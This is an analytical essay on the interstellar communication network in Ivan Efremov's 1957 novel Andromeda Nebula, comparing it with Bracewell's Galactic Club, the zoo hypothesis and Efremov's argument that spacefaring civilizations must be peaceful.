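# The Great Ring in Ivan Efremov's Andromeda Nebula, compared with the Galactic Club and the dark forest

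## What the Great Ring is and how it works in the novel

The Great Ring is a network of inhabited worlds in *Andromeda Nebula*, a 1957 novel by the Soviet palaeontologist Ivan Efremov. Its members live around different stars and almost never meet. They send one another lectures, pictures, scientific findings and the occasional warning on beams that travel at the speed of light. In *Ivan Efremov's Andromeda Nebula*, Chumarova (2015) describes the Ring as a union of scientific and cultural exchange, not a political or commercial one.

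Efremov was writing a few years before anyone began SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which mainly means looking for artificial signals. His Ring is an early and unusually detailed guess at what civilizations would do after finding each other. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell imagined a Galactic Club, a community of communicating civilizations that newcomers might join. The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin imagined a dark forest, in which civilizations hide and destroy any others they detect. All three ideas bear on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations if they are common.

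### Efremov and his novel

Efremov (1908–1972), also spelled Yefremov, was a paleontologist before he wrote fiction. He founded taphonomy, the study of how the remains of living things become fossils, and won a Stalin Prize for it in 1952. According to Kremenchutskyi's *The Novel Туманность Андромеды by Ivan Yefremov* (2025), he wrote *Andromeda Nebula* between September 1955 and September 1956 while working at the Paleontological Institute in Moscow. The magazine *Tekhnika–molodyozhi* serialized it from January to November 1957. The book followed in 1958, and George Hanna's English translation, *Andromeda: A Space-Age Tale*, in 1959. Sputnik was launched while the serial was still running, sooner than Efremov had expected.

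Before *Andromeda Nebula*, officials expected Soviet science fiction authors to set their stories no more than ten to a hundred years ahead, and most authors wrote about machines. Efremov set his novel thousands of years ahead and wrote about the people. As Chumarova recounts, this set off a public quarrel. In the summer of 1959, contributors to the newspaper *Promyshlenno-ekonomicheskaya gazeta* attacked his future as incompatible with Marx and Lenin, and contributors to *Literaturnaya gazeta* defended it. The defenders in effect won, since almost every later Soviet science fiction story took place in the far future. SF Encyclopedia's *Yefremov, Ivan* says it would be difficult to overestimate the novel's importance to the genre in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

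Efremov first meant to call the book *The Great Ring*, but changed his mind as the characters became more important than the network. The Russian name is *Velikoe Kol'tso*, and *kol'tso* means a ring. Most English readers know it as the "Great Circle", the name Hanna chose. Hanna also translates *krug*, an ordinary circle, as "circle", which loses the distinction between the two words. In the opening scene of the Russian text, for example in Ефремов (2016), *Туманность Андромеды. Час Быка*, a starship is flying its fifth *krug*. A few pages later, the people of a distant planet talk to other worlds "along the Great *Kol'tso*", much as one talks along a line.

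No working signal in the novel travels faster than light, and this explains nearly everything unusual about the Ring. The novel gives distances in parsecs. A parsec is 3.26 light years, so a signal takes 3.26 years to cross it, and a question and its answer take twice as long.

### How Earth joined

Yefremov explains most of how the Ring works in the second chapter of *Andromeda*. Veda Kong, a historian, is to lecture by beam to the planet of a dim red star, Ross 614. The lecture covers human history up to the communist world she lives in, including how Earth joined the Ring.

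Scientists had long known that powerful streams of radiation reached Earth from space, but they thought these were natural. Some were in fact calls from other worlds and messages passing round the Ring. Then engineers learned to concentrate energy into beams that do not spread, which gave Earth steady contact with its satellites, and an Indian scientist, Kam Amat, began experimenting with television receivers on them. He tried every combination of wavelengths he could for decades, and eventually caught a picture from 61 Cygni, a double star near the Sun. It showed a man, not like us but undoubtedly a man, pointing to an inscription. That was 808 years before Veda Kong's lecture, and the people of her time date their era from it.

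Efremov's novel implicitly resolves the Fermi paradox. Signals from other civilizations had always been reaching Earth, but nobody there had the right receiver.

Deciphering the inscription took another ninety years. It was a greeting to new brothers joining the family, and it continued, "Separated by space and time we are united by intellect". Veda Kong tells her listeners that the Ring's language, a system of symbols, drawings and maps, proved easy to learn, which seems slightly at odds with the ninety years it took to read two sentences. Within two hundred years, people on Earth had translation machines and were conversing with the planetary systems of the nearest stars. They could also send and receive whole pictures of life on different worlds.

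The people of Ross 614 seem to have been quicker. They first called fifty-two years before the lecture and have since mastered the language. Their star is four parsecs away, and a signal takes thirteen years to cross that distance, so fifty-two years is only enough time for two questions and two answers. Since they cannot have learned the language by asking, strangers must be able to work out a language for the Ring mostly from the messages they receive.

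### One evening's transmission

Transmissions around the Ring follow a common timetable of one every eight days, or forty-five a year. The timetable is based on the "galactic second". Eight days are one hundred-thousandth of a galactic second, which makes a galactic second about 2,190 years. A galactic day is one rotation of the Galaxy. If it has 86,400 seconds like an ordinary day, it lasts roughly 190 million years, which is the right order of magnitude for the Galaxy's actual rotation period.

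The reason for a timetable is the cost. Half an hour before the session an alarm goes out to every power station, factory, transport line and radio station on Earth, telling them to stop their output and store energy instead. Sending takes 43 per cent of the planet's power resources. Receiving takes 8 per cent, because the operators must hold open a channel through the atmosphere even to listen. Nobody can afford to listen all the time, so anyone who sends outside the agreed hours is probably wasting the effort. (The clock settles only when to send. A beam arrives whenever the distance dictates, so the listeners must still work out their own opening hours for each star.)

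Transmissions strain Earth's power supply while they last but use little of its energy over a year. The session with Ross 614 lasts three-quarters of an hour. Forty-five sessions of that length add up to 33.75 hours, or 0.385 per cent of a year, so on this timetable Earth addresses the rest of the Galaxy for less than a day and a half each year. If each session draws 43 per cent of Earth's power from beginning to end, the transmissions use about 0.17 per cent of a year's output.

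Power from 1,760 stations goes to the top of Mount Kenya, near the equator. From there a column of energy cuts a channel through the atmosphere to a satellite at a height of 36,000 kilometres, which circles once a day and so stays above the mountain. Real communications satellites now orbit at that height. An observer on board, Goor Hahn, switches on the other stations around the planet. A second large satellite, Number 57, follows a different orbit and works with an observatory in Tibet, where conditions for forming the channel are better but contact is intermittent. Ross 614 has the better line to Number 57 that evening, so Hahn sends the lecture through that satellite.

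Veda Kong lectures from a metal dais while machines translate her words into the Ring's language. Thirteen years later, receivers on the other planet will record the signals in universal symbols, and if the inhabitants have translation machines, they will hear the lecture in their own speech. Darr Veter, the official who runs Earth's side of the network, regrets that they will not hear her voice but consoles himself that they will see her. He reasons that eyes everywhere have to use the light that gets through an atmosphere, although ears may differ from world to world. For the same reason, the governing Council always has beautiful women read Earth's messages, a choice that also reflects the manners of 1957.

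The Ring's transmissions are only loosely broadcasts, because they are directed to particular recipients rather than sent in all directions. The lecture is addressed to one star, identified by a string of letters and figures, and the message that arrives afterwards from 61 Cygni opens with the call sign of the solar system. The publisher's note to Ефремов accurately describes the Ring as a system of interstellar links by directed beams. Outsiders can still pick up a beam by chance, as Kam Amat may have done.

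Relaying and storage join these separate lines into a ring. Earth gets regular news from its "old friends" at 61 Cygni, and sometimes from 107 Ophiuchi, and they pass on what they have received from farther away. Earth's direct contacts reach no farther than Deneb, 122 parsecs away. Anything from beyond comes irregularly, by luck, or from the memory machines of other members, which store received transmissions so that people can study them or send them on later. Earth's machine fills kilometres of corridors with billions of cells. Its director, Junius Antus, belongs to a small group of scholars who decide what to keep permanently and what to release as general information. Some of what the Ring provides is very practical. People on Earth learned of anameson, their starship fuel, from observations of the great stars received through the Ring.

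When the planet Zirda transmits nothing for seventy years, Earth, as the nearest member of the Ring, has a duty to find out why and sends a ship.

### What distance does to the exchange

After the lecture, Darr Veter's group switches to reception. The Director of External Relations of 61 Cygni appears and reports that his people have by chance caught a transmission from senders who do not know the common language and are wasting energy by transmitting during the Ring's hours of silence. His people have answered and will know the result in three-tenths of a galactic second. Darr Veter works that out as six hundred years and mutters, "A lot of good that will do us!"

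The recording that follows, the emotional centre of the chapter, comes from a planet of Epsilon Tucanae, about ninety parsecs away. It shows a violet sea with a colossal statue in it, then a hall where red-skinned people, astonishingly like humans, present the history of their planet in pictures. Two of them dance. A young woman points to one star after another on the ceiling, and a panel shows what her people know of the planets there, which are mostly deserts and oceans. Then she opens her arms and appeals for friendship with the people of other worlds.

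The watchers notice that her map shows no civilized neighbours, though a system in the direction of Eridanus belongs to the Ring. Darr Veter explains that the system joined 275 years ago, while her message is about three hundred years old. She is long dead, but her people have probably heard of the Ring by now.

Efremov gives enough figures to compare the delays. The years below are calculated from his distances, except in the last two rows, where the parsecs are calculated from his years.

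| Source of the message | Distance in parsecs | Years one way | Years for question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross 614 | 4 | 13 | 26 |
| Epsilon Tucanae | 90 | 293 | 587 |
| Deneb | 122 | 398 | 795 |
| Centre of the Galaxy | about 6,100 | about 20,000 | about 40,000 |
| Andromeda Nebula | about 460,000 | 1.5 million | 3 million |

The row for Deneb reveals a small problem. In Hanna's English translation, Veda Kong mentions that Earth recently received an "answer" from Deneb's fourteen planets. An answer takes 795 years, and first contact was 808 years ago, so Earth would have had to call Deneb about thirteen years after Kam Amat's discovery, when nobody could yet read the greeting from a nearby civilization. Had people waited the ninety years until they could read it, the reply would still be about seventy-seven years away. Someone may have beamed the symbols to Deneb without understanding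 them. More likely, "answer" is a loose word for a message that the people of Deneb sent unprompted, which would need only 398 years. The discrepancy doesn't affect the plot, but it shows how little conversation is possible even in eight centuries.

Members of the Ring learn mostly from the dead. In *Дальние миры в романе Ивана Ефремова Туманность Андромеды*, a study of the novel's distant worlds, Sääsk (2020) treats this as central to the book, arguing that contact with the cosmos is contact with the past and that its joy is mixed with loss. Near neighbours are an exception, because they could keep up a slow correspondence. Efremov's people live two or three times as long as we do, and someone who lived two hundred years could send a question and receive an answer from up to about thirty parsecs away. Beyond that distance, the Ring is more like an archive that its users add to without knowing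 who will read it. This may have seemed less strange to Efremov than it does to most people, because his science was the study of how dead things leave a record.

### The revolt against distance, and the Ring's limits

The delay bothers Efremov's characters. As soon as the talk turns to the twenty-thousand-year-old news from the Galaxy's centre, Veda Kong asks why people with such power over nature are helpless against it, and whether they could find a way to communicate without waves. Darr Veter replies that the Academy of the Bounds of Knowledge is working on ways to overcome space, time and gravity, but has not yet begun experiments.

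Mven Mass, who takes over Darr Veter's post that night, falls in love with the woman from Epsilon Tucanae, or with her world. His longing is worse because no technology can cover the 290 light years between them. Without waiting for the Academy, he and the physicist Renn Bose later use the Tibetan observatory to attempt an instant breakthrough across space. The experiment ends in disaster, and Mass gives up his post. Sääsk points out that he puts human lives and the energy reserves of all mankind at risk. Chumarova notes that all the crimes in Efremov's ideal society are committed by scientists who cause a catastrophe by trying to hurry progress.

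Sääsk finds so much passion excessive in a rational utopia and traces it to *Agni Yoga*, a religious and philosophical book that the painter Nicholas Roerich's family published anonymously in Paris in 1929. The book mentions "distant worlds" about eighty times and makes leading the planet out of its solitude a goal of the whole teaching. Efremov certainly used it, since sentences in one character's speech to schoolchildren follow it almost word for word. But the Ring's ordinary working is enough to explain Mven Mass's longing. He has watched a stranger hold out her arms to him, and he knows that she died centuries ago and that any reply he sends will reach her descendants long after his own death.

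Efremov otherwise celebrates the Ring, but he uses the Bose experiment to protest against communication limited to the speed of light. The experiment fails, and the Ring continues to communicate at that speed.

Nobody on Earth understands the strange pictures and symbols that keep arriving from the globular clusters, the dense balls of old stars around the Galaxy, and from the thickly inhabited region at its centre. Faster communication would not solve this problem. Veda Kong speaks of ideas "millions of years ahead of us", shaped by life that developed along other paths. The memory machines record the messages, and the Academy of the Bounds of Knowledge puzzles over them. The common language evidently works between societies at comparable levels of development, but it is unclear how well it works with more advanced ones. Unlike the greeting that took Kam Amat's successors ninety years to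 decipher, these messages may not have been written for beginners.

Late in the book a signal arrives from outside the Galaxy, from the Andromeda Nebula, the neighbouring galaxy that gives the novel its title. The scanned English text gives its distance as "45 parsecs", which is evidently an error, since that would make it nearer than Epsilon Tucanae. Yefremov means the other figure in the same text, 1.5 million light years. (Astronomers now put it at about 2.5 million.) Whoever sent the signal did so before human beings existed, and a reply from Earth would take just as long to arrive.

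## Why Efremov expected contact to be peaceful

Efremov believed that a civilization could reach the stars only after it had ended war and class rule, because any other kind would destroy itself or stagnate first. This maturity argument is why nobody in *Andromeda Nebula* worries that hostile civilizations might be listening. During her lecture to Ross 614, Veda Kong points out on a globe where most of humanity lives, and none of the officials watching her seems to think this unwise. The novel gives the history behind the argument, and Efremov's characters debate it in a companion story, "The Heart of the Serpent" (1959).

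### The society that joined the Ring

In her lecture, Veda Kong divides the human past into eras. In the Era of Disunity, nations fought one another over economic interests and ideology. The last century of that era, the Fission Age, is recognizably Efremov's own. People had discovered atomic energy, the world had split into two camps, and the defenders of the old order almost caused a catastrophe. The new order won slowly, as some countries became communist much later than others, people who longed for the past revolted, and clearing away the hostility and lies left by propaganda took tremendous effort.

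In the Era of World Unity that followed, humanity became a single society and eventually adopted a common language. Then came the Era of Common Labour. People put the resources they had once spent on armies into science and living standards, and sent their stocks of thermonuclear material off the planet. They learned to make sugar from sunlight and carbonic acid, which ended the fear of hunger. They hung artificial suns over the poles, melted much of the ice and raised the oceans by seven metres, which Veda Kong counts as an improvement. They kept working because they had found that difficult and varied work made them happy, and they changed professions often.

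In Efremov's history, unity made contact possible, and Kam Amat caught the picture from 61 Cygni only after humanity had united. Hundreds of thousands of researchers in one organization developed the directed beams this required, and it is hard to imagine rival states agreeing to switch off their factories for every transmission.

### A reply to "First Contact"

"The Heart of the Serpent" appears in *More Soviet Science Fiction*, a 1962 American anthology by Yefremov, Dnieprov and colleagues. Tereshchenko (2024) writes in *Tropes of Alterity in Soviet and Polish Science Fiction (1957-1992)* that Efremov later joined the story to *Andromeda Nebula* and another novel, *The Hour of the Bull*, in a trilogy he called *The Great Ring*. In the story, people on Earth have received radio messages from other worlds but have never met anyone from them. The *Tellur*, with a crew of eight, is the first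 ship that can jump across space faster than light. It is returning from a distant star when another ship's beam appears on its screen. The two ships shoot past each other and need more than a week to turn round and meet, and the *Tellur*'s crew spend the time discussing who might be on board the other ship.

The captain, Moot Ang, has a microfilm of an old American story, Murray Leinster's "First Contact", from the May 1945 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. As Efremov's characters retell it, a ship from Earth meets an alien one in a nebula. The commander prepares to destroy his star charts and trains his anti-meteorite guns on the strangers. Both captains say they want peace, but the humans fear that the aliens could trace their course and conquer Earth, and the alien captain is just as distrustful. More than two weeks of negotiation through a robot produce no agreement. Then a young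 astrophysicist and his commander board the alien ship with bombs hidden in their clothing and demand that each crew disable its guns and leave in the other's ship. The aliens agree, and the plan succeeds.

The crew of the *Tellur* criticize Leinster's story because its characters can travel four thousand light years in three months but still think as people did under capitalism, and still have English names. Their main objection is that these characters can imagine only two relations between civilizations, trade and war. Isaac Asimov, who wrote the anthology's introduction and had no reason to mock Leinster, describes the plot in much the same way. In his outline, mutual distrust leads to a stalemate, and the psychology of shrewd business resolves it. Even in the crew's hostile account, nobody dies. Leinster's crews find a way to part safely without trusting each other, whereas Efremov's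 crew is safe only if it has judged the strangers' character correctly.

In his story they are right. The strangers are handsome, grey-skinned people who breathe fluorine, which would kill a human, just as oxygen would kill them. The two crews meet on either side of a transparent wall and introduce themselves with diagrams of atoms. The strangers show fluorine, with nine electrons, where the humans would put oxygen, with eight. Later the crews exchange minerals, textbooks and recordings of their languages. Tey Eron, the second-in-command, and Kari Ram, a young navigator, also bring in star maps that trace the *Tellur*'s course back to the Sun, the kind of information Leinster's commander was ready to destroy.

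### The argument and the doubter

Moot Ang and his crew never set out their reasoning in order. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Crossing interstellar space takes the planned effort of a whole planet, living in stable conditions.
2. A class society that gains this much power destroys itself in war, or stagnates because its privileged groups hold back progress to keep their privileges.
3. Anyone whom travellers meet in deep space has therefore passed the danger.
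4. Reason follows the same laws everywhere, so the two sides can understand each other.
5. People from a classless world of plenty have no motive for conquest.

Much of Efremov's reasoning is an argument about survival. It allows for any number of murderous civilizations, provided that they die out or stall before they can travel between stars, and Kari Ram mentions lifeless planets whose inhabitants died in atomic wars. The argument's greatest strength is that it doesn't depend on the universe being benign.

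Kari Ram also raises the objection that the strangers might look human, even beautiful, and still be cruel enemies. Later he asks more precisely what would happen if they had not yet passed the dangerous stage in their history. Moot Ang replies that this is out of the question. He says that thinking beings could evolve only in a fairly stable environment, because global cataclysms would have stopped them, and that a society can likewise conquer space only once it has stabilized life for everyone and abolished war.

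This analogy leaves a gap. Stable conditions may be necessary for space travel, but a society could have them without being just. Moot Ang also responds by diagnosing the belief in eternal war, which he calls the heart of a poisonous snake, after the Arabic name of a star they have passed. Kari Ram sadly concludes that his own fears must be relics of the age when that snake poisoned people's lives, and by the end of the conversation he agrees with everyone else. But his fears could have been justified even if they came from that age.

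### Could a tyranny reach the stars?

Efremov's own novel *The Hour of the Bull* contains a counterexample. It takes place on Tormans, a planet under a totalitarian dictatorship. Sergei Sergeev (Сергеев, 2024) recounts in *Homo novus в утопических проектах советских фантастов* that its people descend from humans who fled Earth two thousand years earlier. Tereshchenko dates the novel's visit to Tormans to 4030, so the refugees must have left in roughly our century, when Earth, by Veda Kong's account, was still divided. They crossed interstellar space without a united planet behind them. If the *Tellur* had met their ships on the way, Moot Ang would have wrongly assumed that they came from a truly rational society.

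Tormans does support the claim about stagnation. Its natural resources are exhausted. The rulers divide the population into long-lived people, who become scientists and writers, and short-lived people, who do the physical work. They have also invented a myth about where their people came from and destroyed the evidence against it.

But Moot Ang's argument requires that no tyranny could ever build starships, which is a stronger claim than that a society stagnates after a tyranny takes power. A dictatorship over a whole planet would have no foreign states to fight, and it could command the planned effort that he thinks necessary. Its rulers might hold back the sciences that threatened them and still fund the ones that brought them prestige or weapons. The first step into space happened much like this, when Soviet engineers launched Sputnik on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads. Efremov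 could answer that rival states would fund satellites but not starships, and nobody has the evidence to settle the question.

Zirda, the silent planet that Earth's ship investigates in *Andromeda Nebula*, is a different kind of hard case. The crew find dead people sitting in a glass hall on its small moon and thousands of miles of black poppies growing over the planet's cities. The inhabitants had experimented with partially disintegrating atomic fuels, and some of their leading scientists had demanded that the experiments stop. A brief warning also went out through the Ring about forty years before the end, by the novel's dates, but Zirda's government apparently did not take it seriously. Radiation built up unnoticed until people could no longer have children and epidemics of radiation disease broke out. The ship's biologist says that the Ring knows of similar catastrophes.

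Zirda fits the claim that badly governed societies with great power destroy themselves, although its people died from carelessness, not war. It is also consistent with Moot Ang's rule about people met in deep space, because it had ships for travel between planets but not between stars. But Zirda belonged to the Ring, and its rulers were still foolish enough to poison their planet. The maturity argument is about travellers, and most of the Ring's members only send signals, which is easier. Efremov's people therefore have less reason to trust their correspondents than the argument suggests, and distance is their main protection against a bad one.

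### Does unity at home mean goodwill abroad?

Afra Devi, the *Tellur*'s biologist, thinks goodwill grows with culture. People came to understand one another across countries and then across the whole planet, so she expects the inhabitants of two planets to do the same. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but the humans who united Earth already had the same kind of body, a common ancestry and a shared home. Many states have kept the peace within their borders while conquering people outside them. Efremov would reply that these were class societies, in which somebody profited from conquest, and that without the profit there would be no motive.

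That removes one motive, but others could remain, such as fear or a shortage of habitable planets. In *Andromeda Nebula*, Commander Erg Noor and his crew mention a world whose inhabitants died of radiation, and Noor expects people from Earth to settle it within a century. Settling an empty planet is hardly conquest, but a mature society evidently still wants land. The difficulty doesn't arise in "The Heart of the Serpent", because neither crew could live on the other's world, where the oceans would be fatal to them. Efremov didn't write about two oxygen-breathing peoples who wanted the same planet, which would be a much harder test of his view that contact would be peaceful.

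Afra Devi's offer to the strangers is generous but a little alarming, because they are the ones who would have to change. As the ships are about to part, she sketches a plan to alter the strangers' heredity so that they can breathe oxygen, which the crew reckon is two hundred thousand times as common in nature as fluorine. She means it as a way out of their loneliness, and the strangers' captain bows to her.

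In *The Hour of the Bull*, the visitors from Earth are everything that Moot Ang would expect of a mature people. Yet when the rulers of Tormans refuse to let them land, their leader, Fai Rodis, threatens to destroy the capital or drug the population. The threat seems to be a bluff, but it horrifies some of her younger crew, and opinion on board is almost equally divided. In the passage that Tereshchenko translates, Rodis both admits her guilt and defends herself. "Ready-made recipes imposed by force are criminal", she says, but so is watching coldly while millions suffer. Efremov had seen by then that goodwill towards a planet's people may mean hostility towards its government.

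### Minds, bodies and Lem's objection

Moot Ang argues that mutual understanding is possible because thought reflects the laws of the universe, which are the same everywhere, so all thinking must rest on mathematics and dialectical logic (the Marxist account of how things develop through contradiction). He expects two advanced planets to understand each other better than two savage nations on the same planet. The diagrams of atoms partly support him, since fluorine has nine electrons everywhere, but purposes are harder to show in a diagram. Understanding someone also doesn't guarantee getting on with them. In the crew's retelling of Leinster, the humans decipher the aliens' language at once, but the two sides go on distrusting each other for over two weeks. Liu Cixin later based his chain of suspicion on similar doubts.

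Efremov also believed that thinking beings would come to look like us. Afra Devi argues that any species that reaches space will need a body like ours, suited to many ways of life and with hands that can do almost anything. She expects "no mushroom-men, no octopus-men", and no horns, because a thinking being has no use for them. Her argument has some merit. Dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs independently evolved much the same shape because both had to swim fast, as Efremov, a palaeontologist, would have known. But as far as we know, a human-like body with a human-like mind has evolved only once, which is not enough to show that it had to evolve.

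The maturity argument doesn't require aliens to look human. A society of octopuses could also need a united planet to build starships, could also blow itself up, and could work out the same mathematics. Kari Ram also recognizes that a beautiful human face might belong to an enemy. But the resemblance makes it seem natural to include the strangers when Efremov's characters speak of responsibility to all their "fellow-men".

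The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who wrote *Solaris*, objected to nearly all of this. In a letter of January 1964, which Sergeev quotes in another article, *Stanislav Lem and Ivan Yefremov* (2024), Lem called "The Heart of the Serpent" a fatal miscue. He complained elsewhere that Efremov, as a professional biologist and palaeontologist, had no right to think anthropocentrically. In Lem's own novels, from *Eden* to *Fiasco*, attempts at contact fail. Lem also took a darker view of people than Efremov, who thought that they were good by nature and that bad upbringing and bad societies spoiled them. Lem held that people could do evil deliberately and for no personal gain, and that upbringing and heredity only partly restrained them.

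Lem's criticism of Efremov was sometimes unfair. In a 1978 interview he said that Efremov seriously believed aliens could be exactly like us and even white. Sergeev points out that Efremov never claimed this. The people of 61 Cygni are grey, with round owl-like eyes and a flap of skin over a lipless mouth, and those of Epsilon Tucanae are dark red. Efremov also did not think that we would understand everything in the universe, since nobody in *Andromeda Nebula* can read the messages from the centre of the Galaxy.

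A better defence of Efremov is that the survival argument works even if Lem was right about human nature, because a species inclined to evil must learn to restrain itself or die of its own weapons. But this defence supports less than Efremov wanted. A civilization can survive by being careful without being kind, and careful strangers might well behave like Leinster's captains. Lem has the stronger case on whether alien minds could understand each other. Shared physics makes it likely that two civilizations could exchange science, but it is weak evidence that they could explain to each other what they want.

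### Utopia, propaganda or criticism

The story surprised Asimov. He had guessed that Soviet writers would struggle to write about future societies, because social criticism was less acceptable in the Soviet Union than in the United States. In his 1962 introduction to the anthology by Yefremov and colleagues, he admits he overlooked that a Soviet author could begin with "If this goes on" and end with "If only", by showing that if communism continues, people will live under a "reign of love". He regards "The Heart of the Serpent" as the clearest example of this socially approved utopia. He says he does not believe such stories were written to weaken American resolve, though he suspects that someone selected them carefully. He ends by wishing that each side could believe in the other's desire for peace, which Leinster's two captains also struggle to do.

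Some of the story is plainly propaganda. Kari Ram says that fascism would have plunged the world into nuclear wars if the first socialist state had not appeared in Russia, and nobody on the ship disagrees. Scholars have read Efremov's politics very differently. Tereshchenko reports that Mikhail Agursky called *Andromeda Nebula* an apology for Stalin in 1974 and Elana Gomel called it "crypto-fascist" in 2004, while Leonid Geller credited Efremov with opening the way for the freer science fiction that followed. Sergeev reads the novel as a product of the Thaw, the relaxation after Stalin's death in 1953, when many people hoped for communism without Stalinism. In the novel, Veda Kong tells schoolchildren that looking everywhere for a chief is a dangerous path. According to Efremov's son, officials promised his father a Lenin Prize if he put a statue of Lenin in the book, and he refused.

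Sergeev's reading fits the maturity argument best. The argument takes its stages of history from official Marxism, but its test of a good society is demanding: no privileged group, no rule by force and no disregard for the planet. The Soviet Union of the 1950s was very far from passing that test, and Efremov placed the goal thousands of years in the future. When his hopes for reform faded in the late 1960s, he applied much the same test to a tyranny on the planet Tormans in *The Hour of the Bull*. SF Encyclopedia describes Tormans as a capitalist dystopia, and Efremov's introduction mentions the Chinese government, but Sergeev also finds many allusions to Russia's past and present. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, accused the novel of slandering Soviet reality. The editor of the magazine *Molodaya gvardiya* lost his job, and the authorities banned reprints of the book and any mention of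 it in the press.

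## How the Great Ring compares with the Galactic Club

Three years after *Andromeda Nebula* began to appear, Ronald Bracewell proposed a network rather like the Great Ring as a scientific hypothesis. He started from a practical objection to SETI. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had suggested that advanced societies might be beaming signals at us at 1,420 megahertz, and the astronomer Frank Drake was preparing to listen for such signals from two nearby stars. In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, Bracewell (1960) doubted that anyone would try to reach us this way.

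### Why Bracewell preferred probes

Bracewell guessed that the nearest advanced society was more than 100 light years away. About a thousand suitable stars would then be as close to it as we are. To reach us by radio, its people would have to keep a thousand transmitters running for many years, each using well over a megawatt. For nearly all of Earth's history, nobody here could have received the signal.

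He thought they would do better to send a probe to each star. It could orbit at a comfortable distance, run on starlight and wait for someone to invent radio. Its signal would be stronger here than one from its makers' planet, and we would not have to guess which star or wavelength to try. The probe would pick up one of our broadcasts and repeat it, so we would hear an echo. Once we sent the echo back, it would begin its message, perhaps with a television picture of a constellation.

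Bracewell also wanted the probe to carry a large store of information and a computer able to converse with us. We could then get answers within minutes, without the delay that so bothers Veda Kong, but the probe's makers would still have to wait. A reader's comment on Centauri Dreams' *Thinking about Bracewell Probes* (2026) quotes a passage from Bracewell's 1974 book, *The Galactic Club*, in which he suggests that 10,000 years might be a reasonable travel time. He writes that whoever launches a probe or sends a signal must accept that "it will not be he who receives the answer". Mven Mass is in the same position but finds it much harder to accept.

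### Who may join, and on what terms

Bracewell expected only the nearest society to be looking for us. He thought advanced societies had probably already formed a "galaxy-wide chain of communication" and divided the searching among themselves. First contact would be our "induction" into the chain, by people who had done this many times before. According to Space Academy's *Bracewell Probe*, the Galactic Club admits a civilization only when its technology is good enough.

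The Ring's requirement is much the same, but newcomers must do more of the work themselves. Kam Amat searched for decades before he received a picture. One of Bracewell's probes would have come to him, tested his equipment and taught him its language. Members of the Ring help strangers they happen to notice, as 61 Cygni does when it answers the people transmitting at the wrong hours. They also send warnings, but no member supervises another, and Zirda's government could ignore the warning that might have saved its planet.

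The two writers also differ about what newcomers have to offer. Bracewell calls the existing members "superior communities", and his probe would be sent mostly to teach. In Efremov's novel, Earth has been a member for only eight centuries, but it both sends and receives lectures. No one objects that its history is of no practical use to Ross 614.

Neither network requires its members to share a political order. Veda Kong ends her lecture by inviting the people of Ross 614 to join the Ring, and no one on Earth seems to have checked how they are governed. Perhaps Efremov thought the maturity argument made checking unnecessary, but he also has Mven Mass recall reports of planets where small ruling groups used science for torture and thought-reading. When a cry for help from one such planet reached the Ring, the Ring could not rescue anyone. It could only pass on the message, which travelled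 through space for centuries after the senders and their rulers had died.

The Ring's customs require the nearest member to investigate when a planet falls silent. The Ring also recommends that planets stock fuel for visitors, which Zirda did although it had no starships of its own. These customs are more like harbour customs than state laws.

In *SETI Redux* (2010), David Schwartzman, a biogeochemist at Howard University, proposes a club with much stricter rules and discusses what Earth must do to join. According to Centauri Dreams' *To Join the 'Galactic Club'* (2010), he believes that advanced civilizations know about us and keep us in quarantine because our culture is too primitive, and that we could get in by ending war and poverty. Efremov would have liked these conditions, but in his novel nobody has to enforce them, because he expected unjust societies to fail before they reached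 the stars. Schwartzman's club needs somebody to watch us and decide when we have met them. Centauri Dreams objects that Schwartzman assumes aliens want largely what we want, which is close to Lem's complaint about Efremov.

### Leaving other worlds alone

Members of the Ring tell one another about planets they have found. Late in the novel, the people of the planet CR 519 report two planets that circle a green star about seventy light years from Earth. The people of CR 519 are too fragile to live on either one. Earth decides to send a ship, which cannot return for 172 years.

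Grom Orme, the president of Earth's Astronautical Council, says that humans may settle these planets only because they have no intelligent inhabitants. In year 72 of the Ring era, people on Earth debated whether they could settle a planet with less advanced inhabitants, and concluded that any invasion would lead to violence through "the profoundest misunderstandings".

In year 72 nobody on Earth could yet read the greeting from 61 Cygni, so people reached the rule on their own, without learning it from the Ring. They were also less confident than Moot Ang, since they expected a united and classless humanity to end up fighting people it meant no harm. This doesn't strictly contradict the maturity argument, which covers only peoples who can already travel between stars.

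In the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973, advanced civilizations also leave others alone, but they hide from them as well. Forgan's *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) lists possible motives: they might consider us too primitive, think it dangerous to interfere, or want to study us as an example of a developing civilization. In the novel, Earth's rule forbids settling an inhabited planet but not talking to its people, and the Ring calls openly to anyone able to receive its messages. Efremov evidently thought that colonists would harm the people of such a planet, but that sharing knowledge with them would not.

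In another respect the zoo would protect more, because it would close planets like those of the green star to outsiders. The explorers from CR 519 concluded that these planets were uninhabited, reasoning that higher intelligence changes nature enough to be visible from a ship at a great height. Humans would have failed that test for most of our species' existence. Grom Orme even allows that intelligent life may have "not yet developed there", and calls the situation unusually favourable.

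But a zoo works only if every civilization obeys the embargo on contact with Earth. Forgan (2016) points out in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* that a single message or spacecraft would break it. The Ring can work even if most civilizations refuse to take part, as long as some neighbours are willing to talk.

### Could one community span the Galaxy?

Bracewell saw that this depends on how long civilizations last. He assumed that ten billion stars in the Galaxy could support life and that each took an average of five billion years to produce an advanced society. If ten million such societies exist now, the nearest is about 100 light years away and they last an average of five million years, long enough to form a chain. If only a thousand exist, the nearest is about 2,000 light years away and they last an average of 500 years, so they would usually die out before a signal could reach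 a neighbour. Even then, he thought, a few might have become almost permanent and found each other by luck.

Efremov's Galaxy is far more crowded than Bracewell's. Ross 614 is thirteen light years from Earth, and by Bracewell's figures only about two suitable stars should lie within that distance. For an advanced society that close to be normal, nearly half of all suitable stars would need one, and these societies would have to last about two billion years on average. Earth could be lucky to have such a close neighbour, but Commander Erg Noor calls our part of the Galaxy a desert, poor in light and life.

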